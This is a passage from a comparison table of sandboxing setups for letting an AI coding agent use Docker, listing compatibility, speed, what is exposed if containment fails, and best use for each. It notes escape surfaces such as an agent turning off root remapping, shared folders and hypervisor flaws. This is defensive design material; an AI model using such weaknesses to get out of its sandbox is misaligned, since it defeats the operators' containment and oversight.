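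| Host daemon with remapped root | Some images and stored files fail | Close to ordinary Docker | The whole host, if the agent can turn remapping off | Running other people's images without giving an agent the socket |
| Rootless daemon or Podman | Most images, with some network and Compose problems | Slower networking | The account's files and the host's kernel | Linux machines, under a separate account |
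| gVisor with a private daemon | Some programs fail | Slower for some programs | Shared folders and flaws in gVisor | Servers that can't run virtual machines |
| Private daemon in a local virtual machine | Nearly everything Docker supports | 125 ms to start with Firecracker, other products vary | Shared folders, local tool servers, permitted domains and flaws in the hypervisor | Compose projects and unfamiliar code |
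| Claude Code cloud session | Docker and Compose, within the resource limits | Saved images shorten later starts | The repository, attached GitHub access, connectors and permitted domains | Projects that can run off the developer's machine |
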